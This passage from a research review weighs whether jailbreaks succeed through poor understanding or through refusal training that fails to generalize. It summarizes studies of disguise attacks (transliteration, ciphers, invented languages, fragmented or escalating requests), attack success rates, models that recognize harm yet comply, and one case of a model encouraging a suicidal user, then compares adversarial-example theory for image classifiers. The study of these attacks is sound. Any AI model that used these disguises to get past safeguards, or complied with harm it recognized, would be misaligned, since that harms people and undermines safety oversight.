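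The reliable experiments point most clearly to a generalization failure in persona and persuasion attacks, where the harm signal often stays strong while the refusal signal falls. Rewriting a request or disguising it as code weakens the harm signal as well. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work that also found suppressed harm signals, including *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026). A weaker harm signal does not always mean that the model could not recognize the harm, since further training enabled Llama to refuse most code-disguised requests.

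Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues analyzed a 70-billion-parameter model only as a preliminary check because they had few successful attacks on it. HARC also worked on models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. On the larger Llama model, it reduced the success rate of code disguises from 68.8% to 24.2%, a much larger drop than on the 8-billion-parameter version. The larger model may have had a stronger harm signal to build on, even though it was more vulnerable before HARC training. Outside researchers cannot run these tests on the leading closed models because the methods require access to a model's activations or weights.

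## Can the model say what a disguised request means, and does it refuse when it can?

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes a disguised request by asking it what the request means or whether the request is harmful. These tests are directly relevant to the capability account, and they also work on closed models because they don't require access to the model's internals.

### Recovering the meaning of a rewritten request

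Bin Safi tested ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests, in their original script and in a rewritten form. The rewritten forms were Arabizi, an informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters and digits; ITRANS, which converts Hindi script to Latin characters by fixed rules; and Leetspeak, which replaces some letters in English with digits. On average, the models refused 93.2% of the requests in Arabic but 25.4% in Arabizi, and refusals also fell sharply for Hindi and English.

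To test whether the models could read the rewritten text, Bin Safi showed them a rewritten request and four possible meanings, and asked which meaning matched. The wrong options were the most similar requests in the set, so spotting a single keyword was not enough. Bin Safi took each model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the four answer letters, so the model could not refuse. Bin Safi asked each question four times, with the correct option in a different place each time, because small models tend to favor one position. Bin Safi also checked whether each model could pick out an exact copy of the text, and dropped the combinations of model and script where it could not, which left 12 of 18.

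In 10 of those 12, the models chose the correct meaning more than 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They may have gotten some of these right by matching similar sounds, since accuracy was only 47.0% to 75.5% when the options for Arabizi and ITRANS were in English. Still, the models could usually recover far more of the meaning than their normal responses suggested.

Bin Safi then compared recovery with refusal in 600 cases, each consisting of one rewritten request and one model.

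| | Refused | Did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Model recovered the meaning (440) | 79 (18%) | 361 (82%) |
| Model did not recover the meaning (160) | 13 (8%) | 147 (92%) |

Recovering a request's meaning roughly doubled the chance of a refusal, but most of these requests were still not refused. The recognition-refusal table has 361 cases in which a model recovered the meaning and did not refuse. Few of these can be informed compliance, because the models seldom answered rewritten requests at all. Across all ten models, 64.2% of responses to Arabizi were off topic, and only 5.0% addressed the request without refusing it. Most of the 361 are therefore replies that did not address the request, from a model that could have stated its meaning if asked.

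The test also measures only whether a model can choose the right meaning, not whether it judges the request harmful. The models could probably make that judgment, since the five that Bin Safi tested further refused 82% to 100% of the same requests when they were written in their original script.

### Why refusal follows one kind of reading and not the other

Another of Bin Safi's results seems to suggest the opposite. Across the ten models, those that more often responded to what a harmless Arabizi request was about, even by refusing it, also refused harmful Arabizi requests more often (a correlation of 0.96). So the models that read Arabizi best tended to refuse most.

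Both results can hold because engagement measures whether a model reads the script unprompted when it replies, while the four-option test measures whether it can read the script when asked about the meaning. Qwen3 8B recovered the meaning of 85.5% of Arabizi requests and Llama 3.1 8B only 42.0%, yet they refused similar shares, 14% and 12%. Refusal seems to depend on whether a model reads the script without help, and many models that can decode Arabizi do not do so when they reply.

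The correlation may be somewhat inflated, because a model that refused any strange-looking text would count both as refusing harmful requests and as engaging with harmless ones. Gemma 3 1B may be such a model, since it refused 59% of the ITRANS requests but could convert only 22.5% of them back into recognizable Hindi. Ten models is also a small sample, as Bin Safi acknowledges.

If models fail to refuse disguised requests because they don't decode them unprompted, making them decode first should restore refusal. Bin Safi had five models rewrite each request in its original script and then answer their own version. Refusal rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma 3 4B refused 86% of ITRANS requests, up from 34%. The gains were largest where the decoding was accurate, and two models refused slightly fewer Arabizi requests than before. When a model decoded a dangerous word as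 a harmless one, it answered the harmless version.

Bin Safi points out that refusal training in more scripts would not directly address this failure. It could still help models that already read the script well. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model tested, engaged with the most Arabizi requests and also gave specific harmful help most often, on 4.0% of them. More capable models may therefore read such requests more easily but have more trouble refusing them.

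### How few of these attacks succeeded

The models gave 12,000 responses to harmful requests in the original and rewritten scripts combined. Of these, 548 were on topic and not refusals, but a second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 116. The other 432 included safety warnings and general remarks. Counting all 548 as successful attacks would overstate the harm almost fivefold.

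For Arabizi, the attack success rate is 74.6% if any non-refusal counts, 5.0% if the response must address the request, and 0.75% if it must contain specific harmful help. By the strictest standard, rewriting did not work as an attack. Bin Safi's figures for each model add up to 50 harmful answers to the 6,000 rewritten requests, which leaves 66 for the 6,000 in the original scripts. Responses were limited to 96 tokens, but harmful content remained rare when Bin Safi allowed 256.

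Refusals did fall sharply, but this is poor evidence for either account of jailbreaks, because both are meant to explain why models answer harmful requests and these models mostly didn't answer them.

### Equal success rates with unequal understanding

Larger models do answer disguised requests. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six larger models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 105 harmful tasks in plain English and in six disguises. They counted a task as recovered if the model identified it and responded to it, whether by helping or refusing. A response that only translated the request did not count.

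The table gives the percentage of tasks recovered, then the percentage that received harmful help. Toki Pona is an invented language with a tiny vocabulary, so translating into it loses detail. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter by a fixed number of places.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100.0 / 0.0 | 99.0 / 1.9 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Toki Pona | 15.2 / 2.9 | 72.4 / 56.2 | 41.0 / 28.6 |
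| Yoruba | 41.0 / 12.4 | 97.1 / 21.0 | 81.0 / 52.4 |
| Caesar cipher | 96.2 / 2.9 | 100.0 / 1.9 | 99.0 / 0.0 |
| Formal logic | 94.3 / 52.4 | 88.6 / 49.5 | 96.2 / 24.8 |

GPT-4o gave harmful help on three tasks in Toki Pona and three in the cipher, so its attack success rate was the same in both. But it recovered the meaning of only 16 tasks in Toki Pona, compared with 101 in the cipher. We can learn much about its safety only from the cipher result, because it seldom understood the requests in Toki Pona.

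These three models could read requests in the cipher and also refused them, almost never giving harmful help. Wei and colleagues had expected ROT13, a cipher of the same type, to become a weakness once models could read it reliably. When requests were written in formal logic, GPT-4o understood nearly as many tasks but helped with 55 of them. A generalization failure explains that difference more easily than a lack of understanding does.

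In the recognition-refusal table, almost all the harmful answers fall in the row for recovered tasks. Jiang and colleagues counted more than 700 harmful responses out of 6,300, and in only 17 of those had the model not recovered the task. This pattern is close to inevitable, and it rules out only the crudest version of the capability account, in which the model does not know what it is being asked.

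Jiang and colleagues also rewrote the Toki Pona requests in English at three levels of explicitness. In every model, recovery rose by 15 to 41 percentage points from the vaguest version to the clearest. Harmful help rose in some models but not in others. If poor understanding were the main cause of harmful help, the clearer requests should have reduced it in every model.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues added known jailbreak templates to the Toki Pona requests and allowed five attempts at each. The models identified at least 99% of the tasks in at least one attempt, but the share of tasks they gave harmful help with ranged from 39.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 97.1% for DeepSeek V3.2. Being able to identify a task evidently did not stop the models from helping with it, though the comparison is loose because a model might identify the task in one attempt and give harmful help in another.

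Human reviewers also found less harm than the automated judge did. For GPT-4o, the judge found harmful help on 52.4% of these tasks and a human reviewer found it on 17.1%, although the reviewer saw only one response per task and the judge saw all five. In the plain Toki Pona test, the judge and two human reviewers saw the same responses from Gemini 3 Flash. The judge rated 56.2% of them harmful, compared with 25.7% that both reviewers rated harmful and 41.0% that at least one did.

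The measure of understanding is no more reliable. The judge found that Qwen3-Max recovered 41.0% of the Toki Pona tasks, while the two readers put the figure at 24.8% and 6.7%. Errors of this size are too small to account for GPT-4o's gap between 15% and 96%, but they may account for smaller differences in the table.

### When a model is too weak to be harmful

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often models appear safe only because they lack ability. They gave ten models harmful requests along with a link to a web page that would help with the task. If a model opened the page, they judged the answer it then wrote. They varied the languages of the request, the page and the required answer.

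When the page and the answer had to be in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of 200 harmless answers from four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% were failures of ability, in which the model blamed the language or produced nothing usable. For Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals and 79.2% were failures of ability. Some vague answers could have been deliberate, and not counting these as failures lowers the failure share to 34.5% for Chinese and Hindi and 62.5% for Igbo and Swahili. An automated judge sorted the answers, and no person checked its categories. Among larger models, refusals made up at least 70% of harmless answers in all four languages.

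Nawal and colleagues also asked the models to summarize the goal of each translated request in English. The small models managed this for 99.2% of requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% of all answers in English to 52.7% in those four languages, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0% and refusals stayed at about 25%. The small models looked safer in these languages because they were less able to do the task.

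The researchers then separated the requests that the small models had understood from those they had not, leaving out requests for copyrighted text. The models answered understood requests harmfully at about the same rate in English (67.9%) as in the other languages (71.0%). For requests they did not understand, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages. Better comprehension would probably have made these models more harmful, at least without further safety training.

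The experiment does not show whether the 53.7% were capability failures. The models gave harmful help with requests whose goal they could not state, but the page they had opened was in English and directly assisted with the task. A model could have copied from the page without understanding the request, or it could have recognized the harm from the page itself.

### Asking a model to judge the request instead of answering it

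Recognition also includes whether a model considers a request harmful. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) studied this in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, using models they had deliberately made unsafe. They made three unsafe versions each of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the first on examples of harmful answers, trained the second with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and edited the third to remove its refusal direction. All three methods produced models that complied with nearly every harmful request.

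Kabir and Tiganj then asked each model to rate harmful requests instead of answering them. Each model judged whether a request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and whether it sought usable harmful guidance. Models trained by reinforcement learning gave much the same ratings as the originals and still classified as harmful the requests they would have answered. The fine-tuned models mostly lost this ability. Editing out the refusal direction left Llama's judgments almost intact but weakened Qwen's.

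The researchers also tested whether the surviving judgments could affect behavior. They added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering, and rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5.

| | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 2.7 |
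| Llama, fine-tuned | 4.9 | 2.5 |

For Qwen, the instruction worked only in the models whose judgments had remained intact. Kabir and Tiganj describe its effect on the fine-tuned models as negligible, but the fine-tuned Llama improved as much as the Llama trained by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned Llama's poor ratings may therefore have understated what it could still recognize.

Fine-tuning had also damaged the models more generally. Llama's score on a set of grade-school math problems fell from 76.9% to 2.4%, so a failure to rate requests correctly may not reflect a specific loss of moral judgment. The two kinds of training also used very different settings, with a learning rate a hundred times higher for fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a model can still judge harm but stop acting on that judgment, though prompts that jailbreak an unaltered model may work differently.

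Unaltered models can show the same gap. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open models clearly identified a practice as harmful but still gave guidance on it when asked an operational question. The rate was 4% for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance. Differences in recognition cannot explain that range, because the model had identified the harm in every case counted. Developers may have trained their models thoroughly to refuse help with trafficking but hardly at all to refuse help with surveillance, which is often legal.

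*Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a case outside the usual jailbreak setting. A model assessed a simulated user's distress and correctly noted that she intended to die. The model then received this assessment as part of its instructions, but still wrote a reply that encouraged her.

### Harm that the model has to infer

In most of these experiments, the harm was plain once the model had decoded the request. The capability account is more plausible when recognizing the purpose depends on context, expert knowledge or several pieces of information taken together. *Beyond Context* (Hussain, Salahuddin and Papadimitratos, 2025) argues that current models cannot understand context or recognize a user's intent, and that attackers exploit this with emotional appeals, academic pretexts and gradual disclosure. The success of such attacks is consistent with this view, but the model could equally have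 identified the intent as possibly harmful and helped anyway.

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, each either whole or split into two to four incomplete fragments. A neutral final question asked the model to put the information together. A response counted as unsafe only if it fully achieved the harmful goal.

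Every model responded safely every time it saw the whole request. When the request was split into fragments, the average share of safe responses fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on how much the model had to infer. Placing the fragments in a text of 64,000 tokens lowered that share to between 40% and 45%, while 95% of responses to the whole request were still safe.

The models could put the fragments together. When Fu and colleagues split harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed 95% to 100% of them. This does not show that it judged the harmful requests correctly, so the researchers also examined its written reasoning in 900 harmful cases. They separated the cases where it failed to identify the harm from those where it gave a warning and then complied.

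| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low effort, more than three quarters of the unsafe responses showed no recognition of harm. This is some of the best evidence for capability failures in these experiments, because the model had assembled a harmful goal and apparently did not recognize it as harmful. At high effort, cases of unrecognized harm were much rarer and made up just over half of the unsafe responses. The model could therefore recognize most of these goals, but often needed more computation to do so.

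Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what the model recognized. At low effort, the model wrote only about 300 characters on average, and it may have noticed harm that it did not mention. The differences between models also suggest that ability is not the only factor. On the fragments that required the most inference, without any surrounding text, GPT-5.2 responded safely 92% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 28%. Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to be that much worse at working out what four short fragments mean together.

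A conversation can also hide a harmful purpose. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared harmful goals stated in a single message with the same goals pursued over a simulated conversation, in which each question built on the model's last reply. All three models tested gave much more harmful responses in conversation. Broomfield and colleagues had found little average difference when they only split a request across several messages, so gradual escalation may matter more than the number of turns. The result does not show whether the models failed to recognize the goal or recognized it but were less likely to refuse each small step.

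In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, remarks that implied a stereotype without openly hostile words. They had the models identify the unstated assumption and then draw further conclusions from it. This attack succeeded 77.7% of the time on average, compared with 23.3% for direct requests.

The models could evidently infer the assumption, and by the second step it was written out in the conversation, so a failure to recognize implied meaning cannot explain why they extended it. Chen and colleagues blame safety training that pairs prompts with responses but omits the implied context. Their explanation describes a failure of generalization. Some of the models may also have been describing a prejudiced person's conclusion without endorsing it. If the judge counted those descriptions as harmful,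 the attack would seem more effective than it was.

Requests that use specialist terms seem a good place to look for capability failures, because a model might not know that an obscure chemical name refers to an explosive. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,000 hazardous requests built around such terms in six scientific fields. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful responses to 84.9% of them and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. The researchers kept only requests that could draw a harmful answer from at least one of three small models, so the set favors requests that tend to succeed.

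A model that gives a correct answer about a dangerous substance usually knows what the substance is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge, against 43.3% for human experts, and that models varied in how often they refused dangerous scientific questions. Jiang, Ma and colleagues also report that open models specialized in science were markedly less safe. If missing knowledge were the main problem, those models should have been safer. Specialization may have weakened their refusals, or they may have had less safety training. A stronger test would be to give a model the same request twice, once with the substance's common name and once with its technical name, and to ask it separately what the technical name means.

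### Requests that do not reveal their purpose

A model can infer a hidden purpose only if the text contains enough evidence of it. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how models handle mental health crises, finds that they have difficulty with indirect messages and requests for information. Some of its examples contain signs of a crisis, and missing those signs is a failure of comprehension. In another example, the user asks only how to get an everyday object. A counselor who saw only that question could not tell whether the person was in danger, so the model's answer is not evidence of poor comprehension. The model could still ask what the object is for.

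*OpenSafeIntent* helps separate these situations by varying the stated intent. When the intent is ambiguous, the desired response is limited help instead of a refusal. The benchmark also rewords the ambiguous requests to check whether small changes in phrasing alter the response, which would suggest sensitivity to surface features.

Attackers can produce such requests on purpose by dividing a harmful task into questions that are each harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that they then don't need to trick the model. In its experiments, a weak model divided the task and assembled the answers, while a stronger one supplied the knowledge. The stronger model never received a request it should have refused, so this is not a jailbreak in the sense used here.

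The classification of a failure can depend on how much of the request the model receives. *Hidden in Plain Sight* divides each of its 253 tasks into six parts on average, and its developers checked that the parts appeared harmless by giving them one at a time to three guard models. But if one agent receives all the parts in sequence and retains them, it has the same kind of evidence as the models that Fu and colleagues tested, and a failure to refuse could again come from either generalization or capability.

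## What does the theory of adversarial examples in image recognition predict?

Image classifiers had a similar weakness long before developers trained chatbots to refuse. A change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mistake a dog for a cat. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. For more than a decade, they have argued about whether networks make these mistakes because they lack data, size, computing power or something else.

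In the standard setup, an attacker may change every number in an image by up to a small limit, ε. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photos and 10,000 test photos in ten classes, such as ships and horses. Each photo has 3,072 numbers, three color values for each pixel in a 32-by-32 grid. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, sets ε at 8/255 of the brightness range and uses a fixed collection of attacks called AutoAttack. Its scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed on images where AutoAttack fails.

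High accuracy on ordinary images does not protect a network from adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the example of a network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. The online essay *ironing out the squiggles* describes a simpler case, in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but it still misclassified some points on the spheres, which an attacker could search for.

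Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible explanations for adversarial examples: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They count human eyesight as evidence that a robust image classifier exists. They also point out that a robust classifier for the spheres is easy to build, because it only has to measure a point's distance from the center.

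### Too little data

The main defense is adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. The network classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of the attacked test images. It classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly, so most of the failure to generalize appeared only under attack.

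To explain the gap, they analyzed a simple model of data. Each example is a list of d numbers drawn from one of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, centered at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each number has a standard deviation of up to the order of d^(1/4). A single labeled example is then enough to build a classifier with at most 1% error. The classifier uses that example as a vector w, reversing its sign if it came from the cloud at −θ, and assigns a new point x to a cloud according to the sign of w·x.

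One example is enough because the noise in the d coordinates mostly cancels out in the sum, while the signal adds up to about d. An attacker can push every coordinate in the harmful direction, so the pushes add up too. With noise at the top of that range, their total is on the order of ε × d^(5/4), which outweighs the signal once ε is larger than about d^(−1/4). Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w by a factor of √n and weakens the attack by the same factor, so the classifier becomes robust when n is on the order of ε²√d.

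Schmidt and colleagues proved that any learning algorithm needs at least on the order of ε²√d / log d examples, so none can do much better. For a fixed ε, robust learning takes roughly √d times as much data as ordinary learning, and √d is about 55 when d is 3,072. Real photos do not follow this model, however.

How many extra examples robust learning needs depends on the kind of data. When each number can take only two values, as with nearly black-and-white images, a network can erase small changes by rounding every input to the nearer value. In that model, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding such a rounding step also helped greatly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The extra examples may not need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that in the same two-cloud model,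 one labeled example is sufficient if there are enough unlabeled ones.

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main obstacle. They prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about the data, a learner with unlimited computing time can find a robust classifier from relatively few examples if one exists. Their general method would need on the order of d examples in Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud model.

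Later experiments suggest that more data helps in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used image generators to make hundreds of millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. It then trained a network less than a third the size of an earlier record holder, using the same computing budget but more images. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%, so the earlier network was apparently too large for its training data.

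### Too few parameters

A network may also be too small to represent a robust classifier. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) adversarially trained networks of different sizes on MNIST. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) interprets those results as showing a sharp transition. Robust accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance level for ten digits, until the network had around 200,000 parameters, when it jumped to about 90%. It reached about 95% at 3 million parameters.

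Bubeck and Sellke proved a general relationship between size and smoothness. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A robust classifier needs a low L, because otherwise a tiny change to an image could swing the answer. For a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples of d numbers each more closely than the noise allows, they show that, up to constants and logarithms,

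L ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof uses the fact that, on the kinds of high-dimensional data the theorem covers, any single smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere. Its chance of matching n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For at least one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

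A network can thus fit n examples with about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters would need an L of at least about 55 to fit the data. For one with 6 million parameters, the size of the smallest network that Bartoldson and colleagues used for their scaling laws, the minimum is about 5.

The CIFAR-10 results do not match this threshold. The earlier record holder had 267 million parameters, well above 154 million, and still failed on 29% of test images, while the network that beat it had 79 million. This does not refute the law, which sets a minimum size for smoothness but does not guarantee that a network of that size will be robust. The threshold also assumes 50,000 training images, and both networks trained on far more. Counting every synthetic image would raise nd enormously, but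 a network that trains on each image only about once may never fit them below the noise level, in which case the law does not apply.

The right value of d is also uncertain. Photos of real objects fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and Bubeck and Sellke hope that their law holds with d replaced by this smaller "effective dimension". Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class have only about 10 to 20 dimensions. If d is 20, the threshold falls from 154 million parameters to 1 million, which all the networks above easily exceed. Bubeck and Sellke made a similar adjustment for ImageNet, a much larger set of photos, and estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks then trained to be robust had at most about a billion. They call this comparison with real data highly speculative.

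Other researchers have studied how much the factor d depends on assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any data within a bounded region and proves a minimum of only √(n/p), which disappears once a network has about as many parameters as examples. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original formula for a wider family of distributions than Bubeck and Sellke covered, but adds a condition on the network.

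*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* finds that model size matters more than the amount of data. Ten times more data reduced attack success by about 3.2% on average, and making the model ten times larger reduced it by about 13.4%. However, the attacks used visible corruptions and changes of style, so these figures are weak evidence about the small changes that the theorems cover.

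### Too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn's own explanation is that a robust classifier may exist, and the data may be enough to identify it, but no practical algorithm can find it. They construct a task with these properties. The two classes differ clearly in a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space, and otherwise look like the same random noise. Someone who knew the directions could classify the examples robustly. They then add one more number to each example, 0 for one class and a small value, ρ, for the other.

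An ordinary learner will use that extra number and classify almost perfectly. An attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase the difference, and then only the hidden directions help. Any algorithm that learns from statistical queries, which are averages over the data accurate to within some tolerance, needs exponentially many steps to find those directions. Most common learning methods work this way, including stochastic gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks.

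This result depends on no unproved assumption, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a cryptographic assumption to cover every efficient algorithm. In its task, one class consists of random bits and the other of bits from a generator built on a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can separate the classes efficiently, even after large changes to the input. Without them, no efficient learner can do much better than chance if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This is roughly the assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell which numbers are squares modulo N without knowing the factors of N.

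The quadratic residuosity assumption is less secure than it was in 2018. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies urged a faster move to post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Quadratic residuosity belongs to the older kind of cryptography, and the assumption fails if someone can factor N efficiently, but a weakness in one older system does not necessarily make factoring easy. If the assumption turned out to be false, the cryptographic example would fail too, but the proof for statistical queries would still hold.

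Neither construction resembles a photograph. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn say the most important open question is whether anyone can prove similar hardness for natural data. Hardness could also help defenders. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores the possibility of models whose adversarial examples exist but take too long for an attacker to find.

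### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered training images slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabeled the images with those classes. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, such as "cat" on a photo of a dog. But a new network trained only on these images classified ordinary, correctly labeled test images well.

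The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the class of ordinary photos, although people do not notice them. A network that uses these patterns has generalized by the usual standard, accuracy on new images from the same source. It is vulnerable because an attacker can change the patterns without changing anything a person would look at. On this account, nothing in the network's training favored the features that people use.

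Salvatore and colleagues studied the same difference between networks and people geometrically, by examining the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat". In the ordinary network described above, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photos of a class extend in about 10 by the same measure. The network's set includes vast numbers of images that look like noise to a person. Because it extends in so many dimensions, almost any photo is close to an image that the network would call a cat.

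Their theory predicts that robust networks should have smaller sets, and data from 18 networks fit this prediction. The sets for the most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some images sampled from the set began to look like recognizable horses or dogs. The correlation does not show that smaller sets cause robustness, since adversarial training could reduce the dimension as a side effect of making the network robust. More generally, Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared 144 vision models and found only a weak overall correlation between robustness and average similarity to human vision.

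### Does robustness cost accuracy?

If networks get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, a defense that removes those patterns should make them less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). One feature agrees with the correct label with probability q and is too large for the attacker to change. Many others are each only slightly informative, but together they identify the label almost perfectly, and an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. Any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

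q/(1 − q) × δ

If q is 95% in this task, a classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack. Raising accuracy on ordinary inputs to 99% lowers accuracy under attack to at most 19%.

Real networks also lose accuracy on ordinary images when they are trained to resist adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit on how much an attack can change an image, the 98 robust models were on average 12.01 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary model. The gap was 7.59 points when they were compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. These figures reflect the methods tried so far, and robustness may not require losing this much accuracy.

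### How far training has come

Accuracy on ordinary images and under attack have in fact risen together since 2018.

| Network tested on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, from Salvatore and colleagues | 94.78% | 0% |
| Schmidt and colleagues, 2018 | About 87% | 47% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, the RobustBench record in July 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |

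Schmidt and colleagues used an older attack than the others, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger. Larger networks and more data improved both kinds of accuracy, so a fixed trade-off between them cannot explain this history.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far this could go. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the error. For data of perfect quality it reduces to

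loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. However large N and D become, the loss cannot fall below E. The researchers predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They put this at roughly 3,000 years of work for 25,000 advanced chips.

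To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. They were about 25 percentage points less accurate on these than on the original versions. If people would classify all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team used these human answers and GPT-4's to judge which images were invalid, and rejected 727 because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or like something else. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

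The human accuracy figure is rough because three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and the attacks targeted a network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. But the study does show that part of the remaining error comes from the benchmark, because some of its labels no longer fit the altered pictures.

The RobustBench record has barely risen since. *MeanSparse* (2024) raised it by changing an adversarially trained network to ignore small variations in its internal features around their averages. Its score of 75.28% was still the highest when Bunzel analyzed the leaderboard in July 2026, but it is far below the predicted ceiling.

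### Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

We can treat a model's decision to refuse as a classifier with two outputs, and a jailbreak as an adversarial example against it. Robust accuracy would then be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses in every form the attacker may use. For images, the limit ε defines those forms exactly. Nobody has an equivalent limit for jailbreaks, which may translate a request, put it in a story or spread it over a conversation. We therefore cannot use the formulas above to calculate how many refusal examples or parameters would make a language model safe.

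Broomfield and colleagues' standard comes closest to a limit, since it allows only changes that preserve a request's meaning. But people can disagree about meaning, for example about whether a historical question is as harmful as the command it came from. Invalid images raise a similar problem. When an attack changes what the right response is, counting it as a success makes the model look less robust than it is.

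Successful attacks also differ in their effects, since an attacked image makes a classifier misidentify the picture, while a jailbreak gets a language model to use correct knowledge. Evidence that image classifiers cannot recognize attacked images is therefore not evidence that jailbroken models cannot recognize harmful requests.

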